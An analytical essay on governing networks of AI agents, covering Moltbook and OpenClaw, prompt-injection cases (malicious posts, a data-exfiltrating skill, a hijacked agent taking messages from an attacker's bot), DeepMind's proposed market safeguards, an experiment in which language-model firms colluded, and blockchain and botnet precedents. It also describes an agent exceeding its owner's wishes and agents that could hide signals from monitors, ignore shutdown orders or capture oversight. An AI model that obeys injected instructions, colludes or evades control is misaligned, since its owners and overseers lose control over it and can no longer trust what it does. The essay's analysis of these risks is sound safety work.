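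Suppose the gaps between one agent's posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The average is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the coefficient is about 0.18. If another agent's gaps are 0.5, 10, 1 and 0.5 hours, the average is 3 hours, the standard deviation is about 4, and the coefficient is about 1.35. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the remaining 29.9% were in between.

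This method probably undercounts autonomous agents, because an OpenClaw agent can decide on each visit whether to post. If it posts at random on a fraction *p* of its visits, its coefficient will be about √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half its visits will score about 0.71 and fall in the middle group, even if its owner never intervenes. Skipping visits at random cannot push the coefficient above 1 in the long run, but an outage or a change of schedule can.

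Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown of the site, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Nearly 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall, which would fit if attentive owners were directing them. But Li also writes that scheduled agents didn't need to be reconnected and came back before their owners did, which contradicts this explanation. The 15.3% is best read as a rough estimate.

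The evidence about the most famous posts is stronger. Li looked for the earliest example of each of six kinds of post that had made headlines, and none came from a clearly autonomous agent. The claims of consciousness, the lobster-themed religion Crustafarianism and the cryptocurrency promotions all began with accounts that posted irregularly. Many agents wrote fondly of "my human", but the site's instructions had suggested the phrase. Calls for the end of humanity fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards. Li takes this as a sign that people had been prompting these posts, though a passing fad would have produced the same fall.

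The agents didn't form much of a society either. Almost 94% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. These agents were far from AGI, so their failure to organise is little reassurance about more capable ones.

Some agents did act beyond their owners' wishes. A computer science student set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do, then discovered that it had made him a profile on a dating site for agents and was screening possible matches. He had not asked for this, and he said the profile didn't represent him accurately.

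### One database for every agent

Schlicht said he had not written any of Moltbook's code himself and had directed an AI to do it. The site kept its data in a single database on Supabase, a commercial database service. The site's public code contained a key to this database. This is normal on such services when the database has rules limiting what each visitor can see and change. Moltbook's database lacked those rules, so anyone with the key could see and change all the data.

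Wiz found the fault within minutes of looking. The database contained about 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations between agents, and authentication tokens for all 1.5 million agents. Anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. Some of the conversations included keys to OpenAI accounts, so Moltbook's mistake also exposed accounts at an unrelated company.

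Visitors could change the data as well as read it, which Wiz proved by editing a live post. An attacker could have inserted malicious instructions into popular posts for thousands of agents to read. The tokens gave control of an agent's Moltbook account but not its owner's computer, so the attacker would still have needed the agents to follow the instructions. Wiz does not report that anyone tried this.

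Wiz contacted Schlicht at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. His team had secured the tokens by 23:29, stopped outsiders from editing posts by 00:44 and closed the last exposed tables at 01:00. The team also took the site offline and replaced every agent's token before reopening it on 3 February. Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher, had found the same fault independently.

One team's mistake exposed every agent on the site, but the same team could fix the problem for all of them in just over three hours. If each of the 17,000 owners had run a separate server with the same fault, no single attack would have reached everyone, but many of the servers would probably have stayed vulnerable for months.

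### Instructions from strangers

Fixing the database did not remove the danger of prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. OpenClaw agents are attractive targets because they often hold passwords and can send messages. According to Li, the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway found prompt injections in 2.6% of Moltbook content.

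Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 39,026 posts for instructions of any kind and found that 18.4% contained wording that might prompt another agent to act. Their word list included "use" and "should", so most of these posts may have been harmless advice. Such posts were more likely than others to draw replies warning of danger, although most replies were neutral. Manik and Wang see the warnings as an early form of social regulation among agents. However, a warning protects only agents that read and heed it, and Manik and Wang could not tell whether any agent had carried out an instruction.

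*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a tester who tried to make an agent send malicious instructions to other agents, disguising the instructions as a system announcement, text in an image and changes to the agent's settings. The agent refused more than 14 variations. That is encouraging, but an attacker on an open network can try the same message on every agent and needs only some of them to comply.

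An attacker can also reach OpenClaw agents through skills, which are add-ons that let an agent do new tasks. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that an owner installs from a public collection. Security researchers at Cisco tested one from an outside contributor and found that it sent the user's data elsewhere without the user's knowledge. They also found that the collection wasn't screened well enough to keep malicious skills out. A malicious skill is more dangerous than a malicious post because the owner chose to install it and the agent has reason to trust it.

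### The site and the software since

In February 2026, Moltbook introduced a test to keep people out. An agent must solve a puzzle written in garbled text, faster than a person could read it. A person can still pass the test by giving the puzzle to an AI. On 10 March, Meta bought the site for an undisclosed sum. By June, Moltbook listed 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them with verified human owners.

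OpenClaw spread much further than the forum. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and a non-profit foundation was set up to look after the program. In March, the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while some local governments promoted businesses based on it. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, was easier to install, but it still did not automatically isolate untrusted code from the rest of the computer, and it stored passwords unencrypted. If Meta closed Moltbook, installed copies of OpenClaw would keep working.

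### Many owners, few independent systems

The calculation about 1,000 holders of AGI assumed they would fail independently. Moltbook's agents had thousands of owners, but most ran the same program, all used the same site, and many used the same model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* also points out that the number of agents was misleading because relatively few people owned them.

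Sharing a model matters because it can make many agents fail at once. Suppose that 10,000 agents read a malicious post and each has a 1% chance of obeying it. If they respond independently, about 100 will obey, and almost certainly fewer than 150. If they all use the same model and respond identically, there is a 99% chance that none will obey and a 1% chance that all 10,000 will. The average is 100 in both cases, but 10,000 hijacked agents acting at once could do far more damage than 100. Real agents that share a model fall between these extremes because their instructions and memories differ.

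Using models from several companies would help only if those models had different weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. As models improve, changing supplier may therefore provide less protection.

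Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen language model to pick the best quarter of applicants for the same job. Around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if each employer had chosen independently at random. Some of those rejected were presumably weak candidates whom any competent employer would turn down, so the models' shared mistakes explain only part of the difference.

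Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a group of models provides. If *k* models have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, the effective number of independent votes is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and found an average correlation of 0.391 between the models. The nine were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). At that correlation, even a million models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Variation in item difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the group's accuracy and that of independent voters.

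In a larger comparison, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. The number of problems is small, and an error in the answer key would also count as a failure by every model. But Chen's test of 15 models on a mixture of subjects also suggests that variety among providers helps only a little. The correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families.

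Exam questions are an imperfect guide to how agents behave, and none of these studies tested whether one malicious post would fool many models. Two other studies come closer to showing how agents behave together. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that language models made much more similar choices than people did, even when they had nothing to gain by agreeing. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) examines agents trading in a simulated financial market. Because the agents tend to make similar trades, they create a risk that adding more agents does not remove. Each wave of trades also changes the market they all respond to next. This can happen even when every agent works properly and obeys its owner.

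A shared model also makes security fixes easier to distribute. If Anthropic trains Claude to detect a new kind of prompt injection, every agent that uses the updated model gains protection without its owner doing anything. Owners who run an open-weight model at home would each have to install such a fix.

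## Google DeepMind's proposal for governing networks of agents

Moltbook's agents shared a website but rarely worked together. More capable agents that did work together might manage tasks that none of them could do alone. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI may first arrive as such a group, and they propose rules for the networks where this could happen. Many owners would operate the agents, but someone would have to enforce the rules on all of them.

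### General intelligence from specialised agents

Tomašev and colleagues call such a group a patchwork AGI and give a financial report as an example. Agent A receives the request and plans the work. It has Agent B search for market news and company filings, and Agent C extract figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends, and Agent A combines the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. With enough agents covering enough kinds of work, a group could do practically any mental task even though every member remained a specialist.

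The main reason to expect this is that businesses don't need the best model for most tasks, so they often buy a cheaper one that is good enough. That creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. Shared protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, help agents find and use one another's tools and skills. If connecting agents becomes nearly free, the network could grow faster than its safeguards. Better software for assigning tasks could also suddenly make the network much more capable, even if the agents themselves don't improve. People might do the narrow jobs that agents still can't, working for a group of agents that sets its own goals.

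The idea owes much to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. In this model, general intelligence belongs to a system of services rather than to a single mind with goals of its own. A translation service, for example, could become far better than any human translator and still do nothing but translate. One service develops new services, so the system can eventually cover practically every task. AI can speed up AI research in the same way, without any one system rewriting itself.

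Some developments since 2019 make a patchwork AGI look less likely, because there is less need to combine models when a single one can do more. Developers have mostly trained large general models and adapted them to many tasks, rather than training a separate model for each. Tomašev and colleagues point out that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours, but by late 2026 the best models often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

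Businesses have also been slow to connect their agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, draws on discussions with companies about how they use agents. As of mid-2026, few companies had deliberately built systems of connected agents. These systems usually passed a task from one agent to the next, often with only one active at a time. Programming was an exception, because coding agents already start other agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. A patchwork AGI therefore doesn't seem close, but many of the same safeguards would be needed if several complete AGIs began to deal with one another.

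### How anyone would notice

A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a patchwork AGI might have no release date and nobody responsible for testing it. To detect one, Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for groups of agents that routinely complete tasks that no member could complete alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They would also track how difficult those tasks are, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents form stable, closely connected groups, which they call "intelligence cores".

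An observer needs records of tasks and messages from across the network to see these signs. A company that runs a marketplace for agents could collect them, but one that only owns some of the agents would see little beyond its own. Owners also copy, delete and restart agents, so the same group may look like a different one the next day. A busy cluster isn't necessarily intelligent either. Moltbook's busiest accounts, for example, probably belonged to one person. The change might also be gradual, in which case the trend would be more informative than any single threshold.

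### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: market design, baseline safety for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Market design sets the rules under which agents trade services and information. Under baseline safety, an agent may enter the market only if it can resist attacks, run inside its own restricted environment, and stop on command. For monitoring, software looks for danger across the market, and human investigators can intervene. Regulation involves courts, insurers, and governments.

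Market design includes charging agents for harm they cause others. An agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay a fee that rises with the amount it duplicates. Instructions alone may not prevent this kind of overuse. Reid and colleagues describe simulations in which language models sharing a resource such as a fishery usually used it up quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

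Safety checks also take time and money, which could give careless agents an advantage. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more. That should work when the buyer bears the risk, but a buyer has less reason to pay extra to protect strangers.

The layers don't have to be perfect if they miss different attacks. If each of the four misses 10% of attacks, and the misses are independent, only 0.1⁴ of attacks, or one in 10,000, get past them all. But the plan uses AI systems to judge work, detect malicious prompts and watch the market. If 1% of attacks exploit a flaw that all these systems share, slightly more than one attack in 100 gets through. Since models from different companies often make the same mistakes, the four layers may protect much less than four independent ones would.

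### Who would operate each measure

Reid and colleagues classify agent systems by the rules their agents share. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may agree on a shared set of rules, or agents may meet in an open environment with no authority over all of them. The market in DeepMind's proposal mostly fits the second type. A permissionless network is much closer to the third, where many of the proposed measures would have no one to operate them.

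**Gated sandboxes.** The market would be separate from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through approved connections, and people would check important actions before they took effect. A market operator can build such a sandbox, but nobody can make every agent on the internet stay in one. An agent inside one may also get out by accident. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used a malicious prompt to make an OpenClaw agent open a new chat channel and take messages from an attacker's bot.

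**Identities tied to legal owners.** Each agent would have an unforgeable cryptographic key, and a central directory would link the key to the agent's verified owner. Agents it helped to create would also be traceable to an owner. On Moltbook, such a directory would have shown immediately how few people owned the agents. Payment companies have begun to do something similar. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase.

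A market or payment network can turn away unregistered agents, but this means giving up some privacy and no longer letting agents join without permission. In an open environment, registration is voluntary. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates many websites use to prove their identity, and note that agents have no equivalent. Cancelling an identity is harder than issuing one, because nobody can reach everyone who might rely on it. Certificates that expire quickly reduce this problem but are inconvenient for long-running agents.

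Agents could use reputation records to check how others had behaved before dealing with them. But someone who can easily create identities can abandon a bad record or invent a good one, for example by having three false identities praise a fourth. A directory of owners would expose this, but it would not stop an agent that behaves well for months and then cheats when the stakes are highest. Language models that summarise reputations also tend to give praise too much weight. According to Reid and colleagues, no reputation system in use both resists false identities and corrects this bias.

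**Circuit breakers.** Stock exchanges pause trading when prices move too fast, and an agent market could do the same after a sudden surge in transactions or when one group takes an unusual share of the computing power. The operator might slow down a few agents or halt everything inessential. It would have to keep the exact thresholds secret, or agents could stay just below them. An ordinary smart contract can't hide its thresholds because anyone can read its code. In an open environment, no single operator could pause everything, and Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

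The proposal would cap the capability of groups of agents. The operator would limit or quarantine a group that started creating agents rapidly or suddenly succeeded at much harder tasks. Barriers between parts of the market would also limit what agents could reach. For example, an agent that runs code could access sensitive data only through a monitored gateway. In an emergency, the operator could disable the tools that agents use to modify themselves. But a group that reached the cap could move to private machines and continue there. The most dangerous groups would have the most reason to leave, so a cap might mainly restrict harmless ones.

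**Shutdown that follows delegated tasks.** Stopping an agent doesn't stop work it has already passed to others. Suppose Agent A asks Agent B to buy supplies, and B asks Agent C to negotiate the price. If A's owner stops A, C may keep negotiating and commit the owner to a purchase. Tomašev and colleagues want the market to track every delegated task so that a stop order reaches all three. In an open environment, B and C may run on other people's machines and ignore the order.

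A's owner can still revoke access to money and passwords, but this works only if the agents check for changes. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who lowers an agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checks the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Having the agent ask for confirmation before it commits would prevent this.

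**Liability.** A court can hold a company responsible for harm without working out which employee caused it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating groups of agents in a similar way. Insurers could then charge careless owners more, or refuse to cover them. Liability can work without a market operator, and even after an owner's agents have left the market, but only if a court can identify the owner and the owner can afford to pay. It is also hard to apply when thousands of owners each contributed a little to the harm.

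To protect themselves, owners can independently limit what their agents access and spend, and treat every message from a stranger as potentially hostile. Reid and colleagues recommend treating messages this way by default in open environments, and cite an experiment in which a single persuasive adversary reduced the accuracy of a group of debating agents by 10 to 40 percentage points. But these precautions do little to restrain agents whose owners are careless or malicious.

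| Measure | Who would operate it | In a network that nobody owns and agents can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on one's own agents | Each owner | Works, but only for that owner's agents |
| Liability | Courts and insurers | Works if a court can find the owner and the owner can pay |
| Legal identity | A directory that verifies owners | Works in part, if others refuse to deal with unregistered agents |
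| Reputation | A shared register | Works in part, if false identities are hard to create |
| Staked bonds | A smart contract and a judge | Works in part, if customers insist on a bond |
| Shutdown of delegated tasks | Every owner in the chain | Works in part, for agents that obey the order |
| Gated sandbox | Market operator and human reviewers | Fails, because agents can use other channels |
| Circuit breaker | Market operator | Fails for the network as a whole |
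| Caps on capability | Market operator | Fails, because a group can move elsewhere |

### What a bond can deter

Under the proposal, an agent would have to deposit money before taking on a task that could do serious harm. A smart contract would hold this bond and return it if the work was sound. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the victim or to an insurance pool.

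Suppose that misconduct gains the agent's owner 1,000 and the overseer catches it 10% of the time. When caught, the owner loses both the gain and the bond, *B*. The average profit from misconduct is

0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × *B*,

which is negative only if the bond exceeds 9,000. More generally, if the gain is *G* and the chance of being caught is *p*, the bond must exceed

*G* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

A bond just above 1,000 is enough if the overseer catches half of all misconduct, but it must exceed 99,000 if the overseer catches only 1%. The bond must also grow with the number of tasks it covers. If an owner could cheat on ten tasks at once, with a 10% chance of losing everything, the bond would have to exceed 90,000 to deter them.

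Large bonds also burden honest owners. If the overseer wrongly condemns 1% of honest work, a bond of 9,000 costs an honest owner an average of 90 per task. People with little money may be unable to take part, so a measure meant to make a decentralised network safe could leave large firms in control of it.

A bond also deters only people who want to keep their money. For a group that wants to cause a pandemic, losing 9,000 or even 99,000 is a minor expense. If an attacker takes over somebody else's agent, the agent's owner loses the bond instead of the attacker, which at least gives owners a reason to secure their agents.

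Bonds would work better on a decentralised network than most of the other measures because a smart contract can hold the money without a company behind it. But the contract can't determine whether medical advice was negligent. Tomašev and colleagues would leave such questions to AI judges, though they acknowledge that attackers might manipulate the judges. They want independent bodies to supply the judges under strict performance tests. Those bodies would then decide who loses money, even on a network that is supposed to have no one in charge.

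### Testing penalties on simulated firms

*Institutional AI* builds on DeepMind's proposal with a theory of how to govern groups of agents. It argues that training may not make capable agents obey a rule when they could gain by breaking it, so their environment should make obeying it more beneficial to them. The theory uses a "governance graph", which sets out each status an agent can have, such as active or suspended, and what causes that status to change. An experimental companion paper from January 2026, also titled *Institutional AI*, tests such a graph on collusion.

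In the experiment, language models run two simulated firms that make the same two products. In each round, both firms choose how much of each product to make. The experiment reproduces an earlier game in which the price of a product is 100 minus half the total quantity made. One firm can make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, while the other firm's costs are the reverse.

If the firms compete normally, each makes about 47 units of the product it can make cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the product it can make cheaply, it can sell 60 units at 70 and earn 1,800. Customers then pay more, even though the firms have never exchanged a message.

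The experiment compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash competed against copies of themselves and against one another. With the costs above, a run counted as severe collusion if, for example, one firm put more than about 84% of its output into a single product, compared with 64% under normal competition.

| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
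|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A written ban in the prompt | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% |

The ban alone made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Under the third set of rules, software checked the firms' output for signs of collusion, such as extreme specialisation. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend it for several rounds. A firm that returned to competing could earn credits that reduced its fines. Over the 90 runs, the software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

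The fines follow the same reasoning as the bond. Collusion isn't profitable if *p* × *S* is at least as large as the gain, where *p* is the chance of a penalty and *S* is its size. In the example above, collusion adds about 356 to a firm's profit each round. A 35% fine on 1,800 is 630, so it makes collusion unprofitable only if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance is enough.

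Penalties clearly worked better than instructions for these models, but how much customers gained is less clear. The software penalised specialisation and market concentration, and the experiment used both to measure collusion. If both firms cut their output of each product by the same proportion, prices would rise but neither measure would change. Total profits fell by 16% under the penalties, but the fines accounted for some of that.

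The simulated market also had a strong central authority. The software could see what each firm made, take its profits and suspend it, and the firms could not leave. The software's rules were public, so anyone could check that it applied them fairly. But firms that know the rules can also work out how much they can do without being penalised, which is why Tomašev and colleagues want hidden thresholds. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. It leaves markets with more than two firms, and firms that can talk to each other, for later experiments.

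Collusion of this kind also happens outside simulations. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Drexler argued that collusion among AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. The experiment partly supports this, since penalties usually disrupted the collusion. It also shows that collusion can start without anyone encouraging it.

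### Is a network easier to govern than one mind?

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be a "more governable substrate" than a single AGI. People can't yet reliably read a model's reasoning, but they can record the messages agents send each other, restrict what each agent may do and slow down their exchanges. In the financial-report example, an overseer could see what Agent A asked Agent D to run and block it.

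This advantage is real but smaller than it first seems. A single AGI would also need tools to run code or move money, and its developer could put the same controls on those tools. A network adds a view of the intermediate steps, but this helps only while people can understand the messages between agents. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may drift towards a compressed shorthand because it is more efficient, and that colluding agents could hide signals in their choice of words or the timing of their bids. Even a complete record of such messages would be of little use to an overseer.

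The advantage also depends on the agents being specialists. If only Agent D can run code, removing D stops the analysis. *AGIs as collectives* describes a group whose members may start out identical, are each generally intelligent and can take over one another's roles. Removing one would achieve little, and each might have large-scale goals of its own. Agents that run on a few general models are already more like this group than like Drexler's separate services.

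A network is useful only if it can affect the outside world, but every connection that allows this could also let dangerous capabilities out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem and don't claim to have solved it. They suggest starting with narrow, controllable uses to learn which connections are safe.

They also doubt that human reviewers could keep up. Suppose that agents request a million important actions a day and a person needs one minute to check each. Checking them all would take about 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. If software passed only 1% of the requests to people, 21 reviewers would be enough, but they would see only what the software selected. A capable group of agents might also flood the reviewers with requests on purpose or learn how to manipulate them.

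Finally, the directory, the monitoring and the power to halt the market all need some central infrastructure. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful group of people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture this infrastructure and turn off the safeguards or use them against rivals, for example by seizing their bonds or expelling them from the market. They propose several independent overseers and measures to stop any one group from gathering too much computing power, but they have no detailed plan for keeping the overseers honest. If agents can leave a market easily, its operator can't do much to stop a dangerous group, but if leaving is too difficult, the operator has the kind of power that decentralised AGI is supposed to prevent.

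## The DAO, GameOver Zeus and Tornado Cash: stopping software with no central operator

DeepMind's proposal assumes that someone runs the market for agents and can halt it. Nobody had that power over three older systems when they caused trouble. The DAO was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. It lost about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, to an attacker in 2016, and Ethereum's users reversed most of the loss. GameOver Zeus was a criminal network of infected computers, and in 2014 police from a dozen countries cut it off from its operators. Tornado Cash is software for hiding where cryptocurrency came from. The US government imposed sanctions on it in 2022, but it is still running.

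### The DAO: changing the ledger

The DAO opened in spring 2016 and had no managers. Investors paid ether for tokens, which gave them votes on what to fund, and a smart contract held the money. Investors who wanted to leave could move their share of the ether into a "child DAO", a new fund with the same rules.

The code for leaving The DAO contained a mistake. Fortune (2026) compares it to a cash machine that pays out before it updates the customer's balance. The attacker repeated a withdrawal many times before the update. Someone entitled to 100 ether could get 3,000 this way by making 30 requests. A programmer had publicly described this kind of bug on 9 June, but on 12 June Stephan Tual, one of The DAO's promoters, said its money was safe. The attack began on 17 June and took ether worth roughly $60 million.

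The stolen ether went into a child DAO. That day, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (Buterin, 2016) that the attacker could not withdraw it for about 27 days, the time the rules allowed for setting up a new child DAO. This wait gave everyone else time to respond, although it was not meant as a defence against theft. The time locks that Goertzel's alliance plans for ASI Chain would create such a delay on purpose.

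Nobody had the authority to return the money. According to Fortune (2016), a group of friendly hackers calling themselves Robin Hood tried to take it back and partly succeeded. They used the same bug to move much of the remaining ether out of The DAO before anyone else could steal it.

Buterin's announcement also described a plan for miners, who at the time ran the computers that added transactions to Ethereum's ledger, to refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, members of the community found a few hours before the software's release that it would expose miners to attack. A miner has to run a transaction to find out whether it breaks such a rule, and earns no fee if it does. An attacker could therefore swamp miners with long, worthless computations at no cost. Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently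 Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argues that the same problem affects any attempt by a majority of miners to block transactions based on what those transactions do.

That left a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that splits the ledger in two unless everyone adopts it. The new rules would move the ether from The DAO and its child DAOs to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, said in *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) that neither it nor any other single body could make this decision. It turned to a poll, with one vote per ether, to decide whether the most important Ethereum software would adopt the fork by default.

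The vote was not very democratic. An opinion piece in Bitcoin Magazine complains that it closed in less than 24 hours and that several people at the foundation owned DAO tokens. Holders of only about 5.5% of all ether took part. Of the ether used to vote, 87% was in favour of the fork, and a quarter of that came from a single address. Miners then had to choose which software to run, and they would have earned nothing by staying on an abandoned ledger. Members of one mining pool, ethpool, voted 65% against supporting the fork, but the pool supported it anyway because the other large pools were doing so.

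The fork took place on 20 July, 33 days after the attack. It moved about 12 million ether, including the stolen 3.6 million, which the attacker had not yet withdrawn. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that roughly 85% of miners were on the new ledger.

The rest kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, on the principle that nobody should change a completed transaction. Everyone who had owned ether before the split now had coins on both ledgers, as Buterin explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016). The attacker kept the stolen coins on the old ledger, and they were worth around $8.5 million in the following months, according to the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini. Having fewer miners made Ethereum Classic easier to attack, and in 2019 and 2020 attackers gained a majority of its mining power and spent the same coins twice. It was still running in November 2026.

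The fork worked because ether is valuable only if other people accept the ledger that records it. A large majority could take away the attacker's coins without finding the attacker or accessing any private computer. They could take away an AI agent's savings in the same way, but not an AI model, because a copy of the weights on a private computer works whether or not anyone else approves of it.

Ethereum was also small enough in 2016 for a few developers and mining pools to coordinate the change within weeks. That made the correction possible, but it also meant a small group had great influence over a network that nobody was supposed to control. An AGI network that could be corrected this quickly would have the same weakness.

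### GameOver Zeus: a dozen countries and a court order

GameOver Zeus appeared around September 2011. It infected computers, stole their owners' banking passwords and used them to send money abroad. Criminals controlled it, but the infected computers passed commands and stolen passwords to one another, so the police could not stop it by seizing one central server. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* estimates that it had infected between 500,000 and a million computers and caused more than $100 million in losses. Criminals also used it to spread Cryptolocker, a program that locked victims' files and demanded payment to unlock them.

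The United States and its partners announced on 2 June 2014 that they had disrupted the network. Police from 11 other countries took part, including Ukraine, where some of the criminals worked, along with the European Cybercrime Centre. The security companies Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike provided the main technical help, and 13 other companies and security groups, including Microsoft, Symantec and the Shadowserver Foundation, also helped. The operation had to be this broad because the criminals had set up equipment in about half a dozen countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

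A court in Pittsburgh authorised the central step, redirecting the infected computers' requests for commands to replacement servers. It also let the FBI collect the computers' internet addresses and pass them to emergency response teams in other countries and to private companies, which could help victims remove the infection. The order did not give the police access to the victims' files, and the police did not look at those files.

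Stopping GameOver Zeus took almost three years from its appearance. Even then, the program remained on hundreds of thousands of computers until their owners or security companies removed it. The United States charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the network, but he was still at large when *Hacker ring dismantled after stealing $100 million* (Kopytoff, 2014) reported the operation. An executive at the British security company Preventia warned in CRN's *Zeus Gameover Botnet Disrupted In Crackdown Tied To CryptoLocker* (2014) that such disruptions are often temporary because new criminals take over.

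GameOver Zeus shows that authorities can break a distributed network without seizing every machine in it. But the infected computers depended on a steady supply of commands, which a computer with a complete AI model and its own instructions would not need. The owners of the infected computers were also victims, with every reason to accept help. People who had chosen to run part of an AGI, for money or because they believed in it, might resist. A dozen countries can carry out a joint operation when they all regard the target as criminal, but they would find it much harder to agree on action against an AGI that some of them considered useful.

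### Tornado Cash: sanctions on code that nobody can change

Every payment on Ethereum is public, so anyone who learns who owns an address can see that person's transactions. Tornado Cash hides the connection between payments. A user deposits a standard amount, such as 100 ether, into a smart contract called a pool and receives a secret key. The user later uses the key to withdraw 100 ether to a different address. If five people have deposited 100 ether, an observer with no other clues has a one in five chance of guessing which deposit a withdrawal came from. With 1,000 depositors the chance falls to one in 1,000, so each new user gives the others more privacy.

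Tornado Cash is useful to people with good reasons for secrecy. One user donated to Ukraine's war effort through it because he feared that Russian hackers would otherwise trace the gift to him. The software is equally useful to the Lazarus Group, North Korean hackers who used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency.

The developers could originally change the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least 20 contracts permanently unchangeable. They then issued a token whose holders could vote on some other features but could not change the pools.

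On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, prohibiting Americans from dealing with it. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the number of transactions fell by about 72%. But the money held in every pool except the one for the largest deposits later rose above its earlier level, so Tornado Cash could still hide its users among many others.

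The sanctions affected users most and had less effect on builders, the companies that choose transactions and assemble them into the blocks that make up Ethereum's ledger. In August 2023, a district court upheld the sanctions, and some large builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still contained these transactions. Those blocks earned lower fees than others, so Brownworth and colleagues suggest that the two builders acted on principle rather than for money.

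Ethereum is harder to censor than Brownworth and colleagues conclude. They consider its resistance to censorship fragile because it depends on so few companies. There were few, but a transaction needs only one willing builder. If a share *q* of blocks come from builders who will accept it, the average wait is 1 ÷ *q* blocks. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so even if only 1% of blocks come from willing builders, a user waits about 20 minutes on average. If the builders of 85% of blocks refused, a money launderer would wait only about 80 seconds on average, whereas the support of 85% of miners was enough to take back The DAO's ether. The transactions would stop only if almost all builders refused them, or if most of the network rejected every block that contained one.

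Six users of Tornado Cash challenged the sanctions in court. The sanctions were based on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The Treasury argued that this covered Tornado Cash's smart contracts. In November 2024, a federal appeals court disagreed. Writing for the court in *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024), Judge Don Willett reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that owning it includes some power to control it and keep others from using it. Nobody has that power over the unchangeable contracts. He noted that the North Korean hackers could still retrieve their money despite the sanctions.

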